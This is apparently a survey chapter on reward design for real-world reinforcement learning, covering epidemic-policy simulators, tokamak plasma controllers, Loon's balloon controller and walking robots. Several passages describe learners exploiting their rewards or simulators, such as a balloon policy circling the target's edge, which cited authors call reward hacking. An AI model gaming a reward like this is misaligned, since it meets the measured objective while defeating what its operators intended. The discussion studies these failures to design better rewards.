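Rewards also shape models of how individuals behave in an epidemic. In *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*, Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2025) built ContagionRL, a platform in which one learner moves among 40 simulated people, choosing where to go and how strictly to follow precautions such as wearing a mask. They trained the learner with five rewards and measured how long it stayed uninfected and how fast the disease spread among the others.

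| Reward | What it pays for | New infections per step among the others, compared with a learner acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | Moving away from other people, especially infected ones, plus staying healthy and following precautions | −21.4% |
| Constant plus infection risk | Each step without infection, and a low risk of catching the disease | −18.3% |
| Constant | Each step without infection | −15.0% |
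| Nearest distance | Distance from the closest susceptible or infected people | −14.2% |
| Infection risk | A low risk of catching the disease at each step | −11.1% |

The potential-field reward also kept the learner uninfected for longest. It is unrelated to the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs removed the potential-field reward's terms one at a time and found that performance fell significantly without either the directional guidance or the reward for following precautions. The constant reward most closely matches the aim of staying uninfected, but it gives the learner little help in learning where to move.

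The effect on other people is less certain. Only the first two reductions in the table are statistically significant. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs suggest that a learner who avoids infection doesn't pass it on, but a run can end as soon as the learner becomes infected, which leaves little chance to infect anyone. Longer runs may simply include more of the quiet period after the first wave.

The learner followed precautions almost fully under all five rewards, which is unsurprising because none of them penalizes wearing a mask or keeping away from people. When people moved at random, a hand-written rule that always moves away from the nearest infected person did at least as well as the learned policies that could see everyone. Policies trained to see only the people nearby beat the rule, perhaps because they had less irrelevant information to sort through. A learned policy also beat the rule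 when the other people commuted between home and work, a pattern where planning ahead helps.

### Leaving the weighting to policymakers

Researchers can show results for several exchange rates instead of picking one. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a reward by Nguyen and Prokopenko that measures health in disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to early death and to illness. The reward values each year saved by social distancing at $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000 and compares the total with the cost of the measures. Measures costing $1 billion must save 100,000 years to be worthwhile at the lowest price, but only 10,000 at the highest. Economists have long argued about such prices, so a government has more basis for choosing one than for choosing a weight invented for one simulator.

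*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) computes a policy for each of five weights, the largest about 3,000 times the smallest. Its charts show how much illness and economic loss each policy leads to, so a government can compare the results and choose a policy without setting a weight itself.

A weighted sum may favour one extreme or the other whatever the weights, as in El Mabsout and colleagues' model of two competing objectives. Varying the weights might therefore never produce a plan with moderate numbers of both hospital admissions and lost social contacts, even if many people would prefer it.

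*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) looks for compromises between reducing illness and limiting lockdown, as well as policies at either extreme. The Pareto front contains every policy that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The simulator covers Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, from May to the end of August 2020. Each week the learner sets the share of normal contacts allowed at work, at school and in leisure time. It receives two separate rewards, one for avoiding hospital admissions (or infections, in a second version) and one for avoiding lost contacts.

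A single neural network represents all the policies. Its inputs are the state of the epidemic, the number of weeks left, and a target, which is the total admissions and lost contacts the user is willing to accept. It learns from its own earlier runs by treating each run's result as the target its actions were meant to reach. When the network is in use, the program subtracts each week's admissions and lost contacts from the target, and the network then outputs the next action.

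Some of the learned policies led to more than 20,000 fewer hospital admissions than fixed levels of restriction, for the same number of lost contacts. At one extreme of the front, prioritizing fewer hospital admissions above everything else meant losing more than a thousand social contacts per person over four months.

A bad policy can look good on a chart of two totals. Some policies trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions while the virus was still spreading, but so late that the simulation ended before the new wave had much effect on admissions. Total admissions stayed low, but infections, which rise earlier, were already high. The network also learned policies with similar totals that didn't do this, and someone using only the chart couldn't have told them apart. Reymond and colleagues conclude that experts need to interpret the policies carefully. A longer simulation, or a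 penalty for infections still active at the end, would probably also help.

Each objective also contains some weighting. Reymond and colleagues use lost contacts to represent lost quality of life, and they count a missed contact at school the same as one in a bar. A government that cares more about schooling would need a third objective, and each added objective makes the Pareto front harder to compute and interpret. Another approach is to learn the reward for lockdowns from people's preferences between simulated outcomes.

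### Use by governments

None of these studies reports that a government used a learned policy to set restrictions. The epidemic model that Reymond and colleagues used had informed Belgian policymakers in 2020, but their learned policies had not. Bolshov and Chumachenko criticise the simplified economic costs in the studies they reviewed, and list testing during ongoing epidemics as one of the steps still needed for real-world use.

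The closest case is Eva, a system that decided which travellers to test for COVID-19 at the Greek border. According to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, it ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020 and handled more than 40,000 households a day. It grouped passengers by characteristics such as where they had come from, and divided the available tests between groups with many known infections and groups with too few results to judge. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta report in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* that it worked at all 40 ports of entry and found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have.

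Eva's reward was the number of infected travellers it found. The supply of tests was limited in advance, much as Libin and colleagues limited the number of weeks schools could close, so nobody had to weigh infections against livelihoods. Mistakes also did less harm, since missing a case through a badly placed test is less serious than locking down a whole country at the wrong time. Either difference could explain why a government was willing to use Eva.

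## How is a fusion plasma controller told what to aim for?

The learned epidemic policies stayed in simulators. Fusion researchers have gone further, running trained controllers on real machines and publishing the rewards behind them.

### What the magnets have to do

The plasma in a tokamak is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Above about 100 million degrees, some of the nuclei fuse and release energy. One set of magnetic coils, together with an electric current running through the plasma, keeps the plasma off the walls of the ring-shaped vessel. A learned controller commands another set, the poloidal field coils, which drive that current and set the plasma's position and shape.

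Physicists often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better. But this shape is unstable, and any drift up or down grows exponentially unless the coils push the plasma back.

A plasma that touches the wall loses heat and may damage the vessel (Google DeepMind, *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, 2022). A sudden loss of the whole plasma, called a disruption, can also put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine's structure. EXL-50U, a Chinese research machine, had 95 disruptions in 251 recent runs, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of them (Xing, Ma and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). At JET, a large European tokamak, better operating plans cut the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%.

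Conventional control needs no reward. Engineers give each controlled quantity a target and usually its own proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sets coil voltages from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. This works well, but engineers must retune the controllers for each new plasma shape. Felici (2022) writes in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning replaces the tuning of several control parameters with "reward function engineering", and that those parameters usually have a clear relation to some aspect of performance, whereas the learned controller is a black box.

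### The first reward to work on a real tokamak

Felici was part of a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center that announced the first such controller in 2022. It ran on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne. One neural network read about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second. TCV can hold a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, so the team trained the network in a simulator. The simulator balances the plasma's pressure against the magnetic forces and tracks the currents in the coils and vessel.

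The reward exists only during training, and nothing on the real machine computes it. It can therefore use quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the exact position of the plasma's edge. Felici lists 18 possible terms, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Current and position | Plasma current; height and radius of the plasma's centre |
| Shape | Height divided by width; distance from the plasma's edge to a set of target points |
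| X-points | Number and position of X-points; distance of unwanted ones from the plasma |
| The machine | Coil currents; difference in current between the two ohmic coils; voltages outside the limits |

An X-point is where the plasma's boundary, seen in cross-section, crosses itself. Below or above it, the field lines form "legs" that carry exhaust to a chosen part of the wall. Physicists call such a plasma "diverted" and call a plasma whose boundary touches the wall directly "limited".

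These terms come in amperes, metres and volts, so the team first turned each error into a score between 0 and 1. The engineer picks a "good" error and a "bad" one. In the version used for the plasma's edge,

score = 2 / (1 + 19ˣ), where x = (error − good) / (bad − good),

with a cap at 1. The good value was 0.5 cm and the bad value 5 cm, so an error of 0.5 cm or less scores 1, an error of 2 cm scores 0.55, and one of 5 cm scores 0.1. These thresholds are still exchange rates between objectives. But a physicist can say how many centimetres of error are tolerable much more easily than how many amperes a centimetre is worth.

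A formula then combined the scores into one number, scaled so that a perfect second of control earned 100. Some events ended a simulated run early and brought a large penalty. Felici's examples are a current beyond its limit, a plasma too far from its target, and a failure of the simulator's equations to converge. Penalising this last event, which isn't a physical accident, keeps the controller away from conditions in which the simulator may be wrong.

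Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the goals set by the reward expanded from sustaining the plasma to holding its position, and finally to controlling its shape. Moving the controllers to the real machine "mostly just worked", but getting a stable plasma took repeated changes to the reward. Felici also mentions trial and error, after which the team found one reward function that worked for most cases.

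Some reward terms correct problems seen with earlier controllers. The two ohmic coils drive the plasma current. When the reward had no term for the difference between their currents, the controller tended to use other coils for part of this job, which put forces on the machine's structure, so the team added one. In another test, the reward covered only position and current, and the controller made the plasma round, which eliminates the vertical instability. That solution works if the shape doesn't matter, but not for physicists who want to study tall plasmas.

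On TCV, one controller raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it, diverted it and brought it back. The typical error in the plasma's edge was about 0.75 cm, within the target of 2 cm. Other controllers produced a shape like the one planned for ITER, the large reactor under construction in France, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. In the case that was hardest to stabilize, an uncorrected vertical drift would have doubled about every half millisecond, or five control steps.

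### Learnable or accurate

The same group returned to the reward in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, looking for one that is both learnable and accurate. Their change was small. They moved the good value for the plasma's edge from 0.5 cm to 0, and the bad value from 5 cm to 2.5 cm. Putting a few errors through the formula shows the effect:

| Error at the plasma's edge | Original score | Narrow score |
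|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Under the original reward, a controller gains nothing by reducing its error from 0.5 cm to 0.2 cm. The narrow reward rises with that improvement, but it is almost flat far from the target. Cutting the error from 5 cm to 4 cm adds 0.08 to the original reward and only 0.01 to the narrow one, so the narrow reward gives little guidance to a controller early in training.

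Which reward is better depends on where the learner starts. In the easier task, the controller starts with a plasma that already has the right shape and only has to hold that shape. In this task, the narrow reward cut the average simulated error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. Tightening the thresholds gradually during training did not help significantly, probably because the learner's estimates of future reward kept going out of date.

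The harder task was a "snowflake", in which the controller brings two X-points close together to spread the exhaust over more of the wall. This time the researchers narrowed the score for the X-points. Controllers trained on the narrower reward from the start usually failed to put the second X-point in place, and their error at the plasma's edge averaged 4.5 cm, compared with 1.1 cm under the original reward. Training first on the original reward and then on the narrower one reduced the average X-point error from 0.67 cm to 0.29 cm, while the same amount of extra training on the original reward only reduced it to 0.54 cm.

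The real machine gave a less flattering picture of the easier task:

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Original reward, improved training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Narrow reward, improved training software | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The narrow reward halved the error in simulation but slightly raised it on TCV. Each TCV figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.86 may be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the simulated range, and that the more precise controller performed worse under those conditions. Either way, improving the reward no longer helped on TCV, and they concluded that the gap between simulator and machine needed attention first.

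For the snowflake configuration, the X-point error on TCV fell from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment to 1.74 cm, though part of that gain may come from the newer software rather than the reward. But the plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over.

The group also addressed the tracking error and slow training without changing the reward. The 2022 controllers tended to settle slightly off the target current because their network received information only about the present moment and could not add up past errors as a PID controller does. Giving the network its average current error so far greatly reduced this bias but slightly increased shape errors. Xing and colleagues do something similar on EXL-50U by adding the accumulated error outside the network.

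Training was slow because the simulator takes about five hours to model one second of plasma, and a learner must get through the early phases of a run before it can practise the later ones. The researchers started some simulated runs partway through, which cut the time to reach a score of 96 out of 100 from about 40 hours to 10. A run on TCV showed no loss of quality.

### Why the worst error gets most of the weight

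Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their reward has only three terms, for the plasma's edge, its centre and its X-point. All three use the formula above with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, so an error of 0 scores 1, 4 cm scores 0.37 and 8 cm scores 0.1. A simulated run ends if the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target.

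Suppose the edge and centre are perfect and the X-point is 8 cm off target. The scores are 1, 1 and 0.1, and their plain average is 0.70. If all three are instead off by 2.3 cm, each score is 0.6 and the average is 0.60. Maximising the average would therefore lead a learner to sacrifice the X-point to perfect the other two.

Subbotin and colleagues avoid this with a soft minimum, a weighted average in which low scores get most of the weight. They give its parameter as −5, and Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, write out the formula for a closely related reward. Extended to three scores, it is

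R = (r₁e^(−5r₁) + r₂e^(−5r₂) + r₃e^(−5r₃)) / (e^(−5r₁) + e^(−5r₂) + e^(−5r₃)).

A score of 1 gets a weight of e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and a score of 0.1 gets e^(−0.5), or 0.607. For the plasma with the misplaced X-point,

R = (0.0067 + 0.0067 + 0.0607) / (0.0067 + 0.0067 + 0.607) ≈ 0.12.

Three scores of 0.6 still combine to 0.6, so the balanced plasma now gets the higher reward by a wide margin. Using the soft minimum is close to maximising whichever objective is doing worst, a rule that Skalse and Abate proved no single Markov reward can reproduce over whole runs. The soft minimum only partly avoids this limit, because it compares the objectives at each moment and then adds up the results.

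A strong soft minimum leaves little incentive to improve anything except the worst term, which makes exploration harder. It can also reward a controller for making the other terms worse. Suppose the X-point is stuck 8 cm out, perhaps because a coil has reached its limit, and the other two errors grow from 0 to 3.8 cm. Their scores fall from 1 to 0.4, but the reward R rises from 0.12 to 0.19 because lowering those scores shifts some of the weight to them from the worst one. In general, raising a score lowers R whenever that score is more than 0.2 above R. A controller that can reduce all its errors together won't run into this problem, but one with an unreachable target might. The geometric mean, which the TCV team used for some of its rewards, doesn't have this fault and would fall from 0.46 to 0.25 in the same example.

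On the real DIII-D, the first controllers held the plasma, but their errors grew as its pressure rose. In one run the outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. Subbotin and colleagues then changed how the simulator treated temperature and density during training, and the next controllers did not have this problem. Over 11 runs, the average error at the plasma's edge was mostly below 1.2 cm. The X-point was typically within 0.4 cm of its target horizontally but off by 4 cm vertically. An error of 4 cm scores only 0.37, so the soft minimum already gave it most of the weight. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, which differed between the simulator and the machine, and no reweighting would correct that difference.

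### Failed sensors and a bonus with side effects

Magnetic sensors break, sometimes during a run. Sorokin and colleagues prepared for this by switching off a random 30% of the sensors in each simulated training run. They then tested the controller in simulation with 33 of the 114 sensors switched off, the same ones that were out of service at DIII-D. Its average error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a controller trained on exactly that set of failures and 5.4 cm for one trained with 10% of the sensors missing. A controller trained with half the sensors missing sometimes lost the X-point.

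On the real machine, the learned controller followed moving targets with average shape errors of 2.6 to 3.4 cm. In one run the X-point was off by 6.9 cm, although two simulators had predicted errors of 1.0 and 2.8 cm. DIII-D's conventional controller had smaller shape errors in all three simulated comparisons, such as 1.9 cm against 4.5 cm. Its designers had tuned it for those conditions, but it doesn't tolerate missing sensors as well. The learned controller's advantage is robustness, which came from the training conditions and not from any reward term. Xing and colleagues also found no clear overall winner on EXL-50U, where their learned controller kept the vertical position within about 1 to 5 mm, comparable with PID, while placing less demand on the coil.

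The reward is harder to write when the plasma has to pass through different phases. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to turn a small limited plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, into a large diverted one. A controller can earn a decent reward by holding the limited plasma and never attempting the transition, so the researchers added 1 to the reward at every step after the plasma had become diverted.

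Since the soft minimum never exceeds 1, a badly shaped diverted plasma that scores 0.1 receives 1.1 per step with the bonus, more than a perfect limited one. The controller learned the transition, but it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified. In three test runs with different targets, the X-points all appeared at about 0.2 seconds, although the targets kept ramping up until 0.6 seconds. Adishchev and colleagues accept that the bonus loosens the other objectives around the transition, and suggest that the unusual shape may help the plasma through it. Unlike potential-based shaping, a bonus added at every step after the transition can change which policy is best.

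The controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and still had one at the end of 58%. Most failures were at high currents, where the researchers doubt the targets can be reached without extra heating.

### Safeguards outside the reward

The EAST controller could have misused its coils, as TCV's did. Adishchev and colleagues end a simulated run if the currents in the central solenoid spread too far apart, so that the controller uses those coils to drive the plasma current rather than to shape the plasma. They enforce the power supplies' limits more directly. The simulator caps each coil current at 12.5 kiloamperes and restricts how fast it can change, so the controller cannot exceed these limits to earn more reward.

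Ending a simulated run under certain conditions teaches a policy to avoid them, but this rule doesn't operate on the real machine. The TCV team acknowledged that its controllers aren't guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions, the team advised adding a separate protection system, such as a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown.

Conventional controllers also do some of the work. On TCV, they created the plasma and stabilised it before the learned controller took over. At DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues tested their learned controller at the end of other groups' experiments and could leave the existing fast loop for vertical stability switched on. In one run they turned that loop off partway through, with no visible loss of control. For a future power plant, they propose defining a narrow range of normal operation and having the machine's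 protection system take over outside it.

### From a target shape to fusion power

In October 2025, Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, a tokamak meant to be the first magnetic fusion machine to release more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the reaction. DeepMind's simulator TORAX models how heat, current and matter move through the plasma, and the partners use it to search for operating plans before SPARC is switched on. They are also investigating whether reinforcement learning can sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that it doesn't stay concentrated on one small area.

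Part of the difficulty will be physical. In Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, the physicist Ghim Young-chul points out that superconducting coils, which SPARC uses, respond with a delay that TCV's copper coils don't have. The reward also changes when the goal is fusion power. Holding a shape is a favourable case for reward design because every term has a target value, and the intended behaviour can in principle score 1 on all of them. *Towards practical reinforcement learning* also notes that the terms often help one another. For example, a well-placed X-point improves the rest of the plasma's edge. Fusion power, by contrast, has no natural target at which more stops being better, and more power means more heat on the wall. Someone will have to decide how much margin to give up for each extra megawatt, or set a heat limit that the controller may not exceed.

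## What did balloons and robots need in their rewards to work outside the simulator?

Keeping a balloon near a ground station is a simpler aim than generating fusion power, and its reward was much shorter than the tokamak rewards. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew helium balloons through the stratosphere to bring internet access to places without it. By late 2020 a learned controller was steering its fleet, and Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described the method in *Nature* that year. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) calls it the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system, as far as Loon knew. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had spent years tuning the controller that the learned one replaced.

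### Steering by going up and down

A stratospheric balloon has no engine to push it sideways, so it drifts with the wind. But winds at different heights often blow in different directions, so a balloon that can change its height can steer by moving between them. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google later released, a pump forces air into the balloon's envelope, which makes the balloon denser, and it sinks. When it lets the air out, it rises.

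A balloon needs pump power to sink but almost no energy to rise. Solar panels power the pump by day, but at night it shares a battery with the communications equipment. A balloon that uses too much power early in the night can hardly manoeuvre before dawn. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) reports that learned controllers avoided this by descending in the afternoon, which stores energy for later.

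The controller has measurements of the wind only at its own position and relies on forecasts for other heights. Every three minutes, or 960 times in two days, it chooses between going up, going down and staying at the same height. That gives 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences, a number with 459 digits, before accounting for uncertainty about the wind.

### One point for being in range

Loon wanted each balloon within 50 km of a given point on the ground, and measured success by the share of time it spent there. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, restate the part of the *Nature* reward that depends on distance. At each step, a balloon d kilometres from the target receives

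1 if d is less than 50, and

0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/τ) otherwise,

where τ is the distance over which the reward halves. If τ is 100 km, for example, a balloon receives 1 at 49 km, about 0.4 at 51 km and 0.2 at 150 km.

Only the first line corresponds to what Loon wanted. The second is shaping, which gives a balloon outside the radius more reward the closer it is to the target. Because the learner receives this reward at every step outside the radius, it doesn't have the form that Ng and colleagues proved harmless, and it can change which plan is best. Suppose a balloon could either hover just outside the circle for ten hours, or spend t of those hours inside and the rest 150 km away. At one point per hour inside the circle, and ignoring discounting, hovering earns 4 points. The other plan earns t + 0.2 × (10 − t), which is more than 4 only if t is above 2.5. Ten hours just out of range therefore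 earns more than a plan with two hours in range.

Loon could have reduced this problem by making the reward drop more steeply at the edge of the zone, as its engineers did at first. According to the engineering.com article *In the Cloud*, the first version penalized the controller harshly for leaving the zone, and softening the transition improved the controller's score. This is probably because a harsh penalty gives a learner little guidance on how to return. A balloon often has to return because sometimes no height offers a wind that would keep it in place.

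The reward also includes a term that discourages unsafe power use. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, ran Loon's controller through 10,000 simulated two-day flights. On average, it earned 426 points per flight and spent 31.8% of the 960 steps in range. Those steps can account for at most 305 points, so at least 28% of its reward came from the shaping reward for time outside the circle.

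### Peru and the Pacific

Loon trained its controllers on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In July 2019 it tested one on a balloon over Peru, while the old controller, StationSeeker, steered a second balloon nearby. Both flew without human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Each controller had only one balloon, so the winds could have favoured either, and Candido compares the test to a single game that luck can decide.

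The larger test ran for 39 days over the equatorial Pacific. A later version of the learned controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, equivalent to about three balloons in the air at any time. Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was known to work very well, which made the comparison demanding. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power.

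The StationSeeker controller headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and prioritised staying within the 50 km circle around the target. The reward favours this behaviour because every point inside the circle is worth the same.

AI Business, a trade publication, reports from the *Nature* paper that the learned controller stayed in range 55.1% of the time and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. It doesn't say whether the flights were real or simulated. They were probably simulated in many different winds, because an average of 40.5% would be poor at a site where StationSeeker was known to excel.

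### What the safety software did

A balloon can fail by running out of power, flying too low, or letting the pressure in its envelope get too high or too low. The distance reward doesn't directly penalize any of these failures. Loon added a separate safety layer that could override the neural network's commands. In the released simulator, for instance, the layer stops the pump from lowering the balloon once the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity, and allows it again above 5%.

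Pasetsky and colleagues found that the learned controller violated this power limit an average of 22 times per two-day flight, even though its reward discourages wasting power. A stronger power term might have prevented some of these violations, but someone would have had to set another weight by deciding how many minutes of internet service a given amount of charge was worth. The safety layer needs only a threshold, which engineers can take from the battery's specifications.

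The choice of controller still matters with such a layer. The simulator's documentation describes the protection as partial. When Pasetsky and colleagues tested a planning method called MPPI, it ended 92 of 1,000 simulated flights early by putting the balloon under too much pressure. Neither Perciatelli44 nor their own planner ended any of those flights early.

### A planner that beats the learner on its own reward

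Loon closed in 2021. AI Business had already questioned whether balloons could compete with drones and satellites. Candido does not suggest that the controller was at fault, and he describes its move from the trial into normal operations as quick and smooth. In 2022 Google released the simulator with Perciatelli44 and StationSeeker. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, built their own simulator to train deep reinforcement learning controllers for balloons on short flights.

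Google's release allowed outsiders to test whether the reward had held the controller back. Pasetsky and colleagues used a planning program instead of a trained policy. The program uses a model of the balloon and the winds to search for the sequence of pump settings that looks best over the next 12 hours. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan and then plans again. This is a form of model predictive control, which the *Nature* paper had considered poorly suited to balloons because the effects of each decision are complicated and the winds are uncertain.

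| Average per simulated two-day flight | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Score on Loon's reward | 513 | 426 |
| Power violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.001 s |

As the second row shows, the planner scored 21% higher on Loon's reward than Perciatelli44, even though only Perciatelli44 was trained to maximise it. If a faulty reward had misled Perciatelli44, we would expect it to score well on the reward and badly on time in range, but it did worse than the planner on both. Pasetsky and colleagues conclude that the reward is a reasonable stand-in for time in range and that the weakness lies in either the neural network or its training, though their experiments don't show which. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the limit was L, the learning algorithm, rather than R.

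More training might not be an easy remedy. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Perciatelli44 had trained for more than a month in Loon's own simulator and then for 14 million steps in the released one. The planner needs no training, and its slower computation hardly matters when a decision is due every three minutes. But it assumes its wind estimates are exact, and its advantage disappeared when the forecast errors were about three times their normal size. Nobody has reported a flight test of the planner against Perciatelli44, so the comparison holds only for simulated winds.

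Doing without reinforcement learning didn't remove the need to weigh objectives either. The planner minimises a cost that somebody had to write:

(distance in km)² + 2,500 × p,

where p rises from almost 0 with a well-charged battery to almost 1 with an empty one. Since 50² is 2,500, an empty battery counts as much as being 50 km from the target. This is an exchange rate of the same kind as the weights in a reward function. But its authors could change it and see the effect on the next simulated flight, without a month of retraining.

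### Why so short a reward was enough

Loon already had a numerical goal, the time a balloon spent within 50 km of its target. This was easy to compute in a simulator and close to what the company was selling, so nobody had to find a measurable substitute, as they would for comfort or good driving. With a single target, there was also no need to weigh one customer's interests against another's. Power was the main competing objective, and the safety layer dealt with the worst consequences of neglecting it.

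The controller also had very few ways to earn reward by unexpected means, because it could only go up, go down or stay put, and it couldn't touch anything. It could waste power or drift away, but both show up clearly in flight records. Dewey's principle that reward design gets harder as systems become more general would predict an easy case here, and the balloon fits that prediction well.

Loon also had more time to correct mistakes. A bad decision moves a balloon slowly, and the controller can choose again three minutes later, whereas an uncorrected drift in a tokamak can double within a millisecond. Loon could therefore test an imperfect policy on a real balloon with little danger to anyone, provided that the safety layer worked. This advantage has nothing to do with the reward, and a self-driving car with an equally simple aim would not have it.

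### The same reward on a cheaper balloon

In *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*, Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023) reused Loon's reward for latex balloons, which can cost less than $1,000. A latex balloon rises by dropping sand and sinks by releasing helium, and it can't replace either in flight. The trained controller kept the balloon within 50 km of its target for 25% of a simulated three-day flight. The researchers set minimum thresholds for releasing helium and sand, because the learner could otherwise have exploited the simulator with releases too small for a real valve to make. This restricted the available actions without changing the reward, as the TCV team did when it removed the misused coils.

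The reward in the 2024 paper led the learner to travel around the edge of the circle, because it could collect more reward that way than by crossing it. The circumference of a circle with a 50 km radius is 314 km, while a straight path through the centre is only 100 km. But a small change in the wind can blow a balloon on the edge out of range.

Saunders and colleagues replaced the flat reward of 1 inside the circle with one that falls towards the edge:

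(1 − tanh(d/20 − 3)) / 2.

This gives almost exactly 1 at the centre, 0.97 at 25 km and 0.73 at the edge. The reward outside the circle stayed the same. Two policies, one trained with each version on winds from November 2022 to January 2023, both reached about 45 steps per flight in range. On winds from February 2023, which neither had seen, the policy trained on the flat reward averaged 14 steps in range and the other averaged 23. The share of flights that reached the circle at all rose from 29% to 49%.

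There was only one policy for each reward, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, the two rewards looked equally good on the training winds, and the second did better only when the weather changed, so an engineer comparing them in training would have had no reason to prefer it.

Saunders and colleagues describe the circling as reward hacking, but Greaves and Castro present nearly the same behaviour as a strength of Perciatelli44, which in one example stayed in range longer than StationSeeker by "hugging the edge of the area". Loon's balloon could run its pump again the next day, so it could stay near the boundary. A latex balloon uses up some of its fixed supply of sand and helium with every correction. The user's aim and the reward are the same in both cases, so whether it is sensible to stay near the edge depends on the hardware.

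### Why a walking robot needs more terms

A walking robot's main aim, such as moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, can be as easy to measure as a balloon's. But a robot with a dozen motors can reach that speed in many ways, most of which would damage a real machine or fail on a real floor. Engineers therefore usually add penalties to the reward alongside the term for speed.

| Term | What it discourages | What a learner might do without it |
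|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Moving faster or slower than commanded | Stand still, or run off |
| Torque | Large forces from the motors | Walk with stiff, forceful movements that overheat them |
| Joint limits | Bending a joint close to its end stop | Use the end stops as supports and wear them out |
| Foot slip | Moving a foot while it is on the ground | Skate across a simulated floor that has the wrong friction |
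| Smoothness | Abrupt changes from one command to the next | Vibrate its legs faster than real motors can follow |

Apart from speed, the user cares little about any of these quantities for their own sake. The penalties mostly make up for things the simulator leaves out, such as heat, wear and the delay before a motor responds. A more realistic simulator could make some of the penalties unnecessary, because a vibrating gait would then fail to move the robot. The number of terms in a walking reward therefore reflects the sim-to-real gap as well as the complexity of what the user wants.

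Each penalty also brings back the risk that doing nothing becomes the best policy. Suppose the speed term is e^(−4x²), where x is the error in metres per second. It equals 1 at the right speed and falls smoothly as the error grows, much like the scores in the tokamak rewards. If the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that stands still has an error of 0.5 and still receives e⁻¹, or 0.37. It also incurs almost no penalty for torque, slip or jerkiness. If walking at the commanded speed incurs penalties of more than about 0.63 per time step, the robot gets more reward by standing still.

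At a command of 1 metre per second, standing still earns only 0.02, so the penalties could reach 0.98 before the robot stopped walking. The same weights that produce a good brisk walk can therefore make the robot stand still when it is told to walk slowly. The engineer can narrow the speed term so that standing earns less at low commanded speeds, but then an untrained robot gets less guidance. The TCV group had the same problem with its narrower shape reward.

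### When the speed is right and the gait is wrong

Users often care about how a robot moves as well as how fast. In a trot, a four-legged robot moves its diagonally opposite legs together. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot told to trot forward may instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet still earn a high reward for forward motion.

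The researchers tested trotting on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot about the size of a dog, using a score with four parts: whether the robot stays up, how well it keeps to the commanded speed, whether its feet touch the ground in the right pattern, and how smoothly it moves. They multiply the parts instead of adding them. If a robot that drags its legs scored 0 for the pattern of its feet and 1 on the other three parts, its average would be 0.75 even though it wasn't trotting, while the product would be 0.

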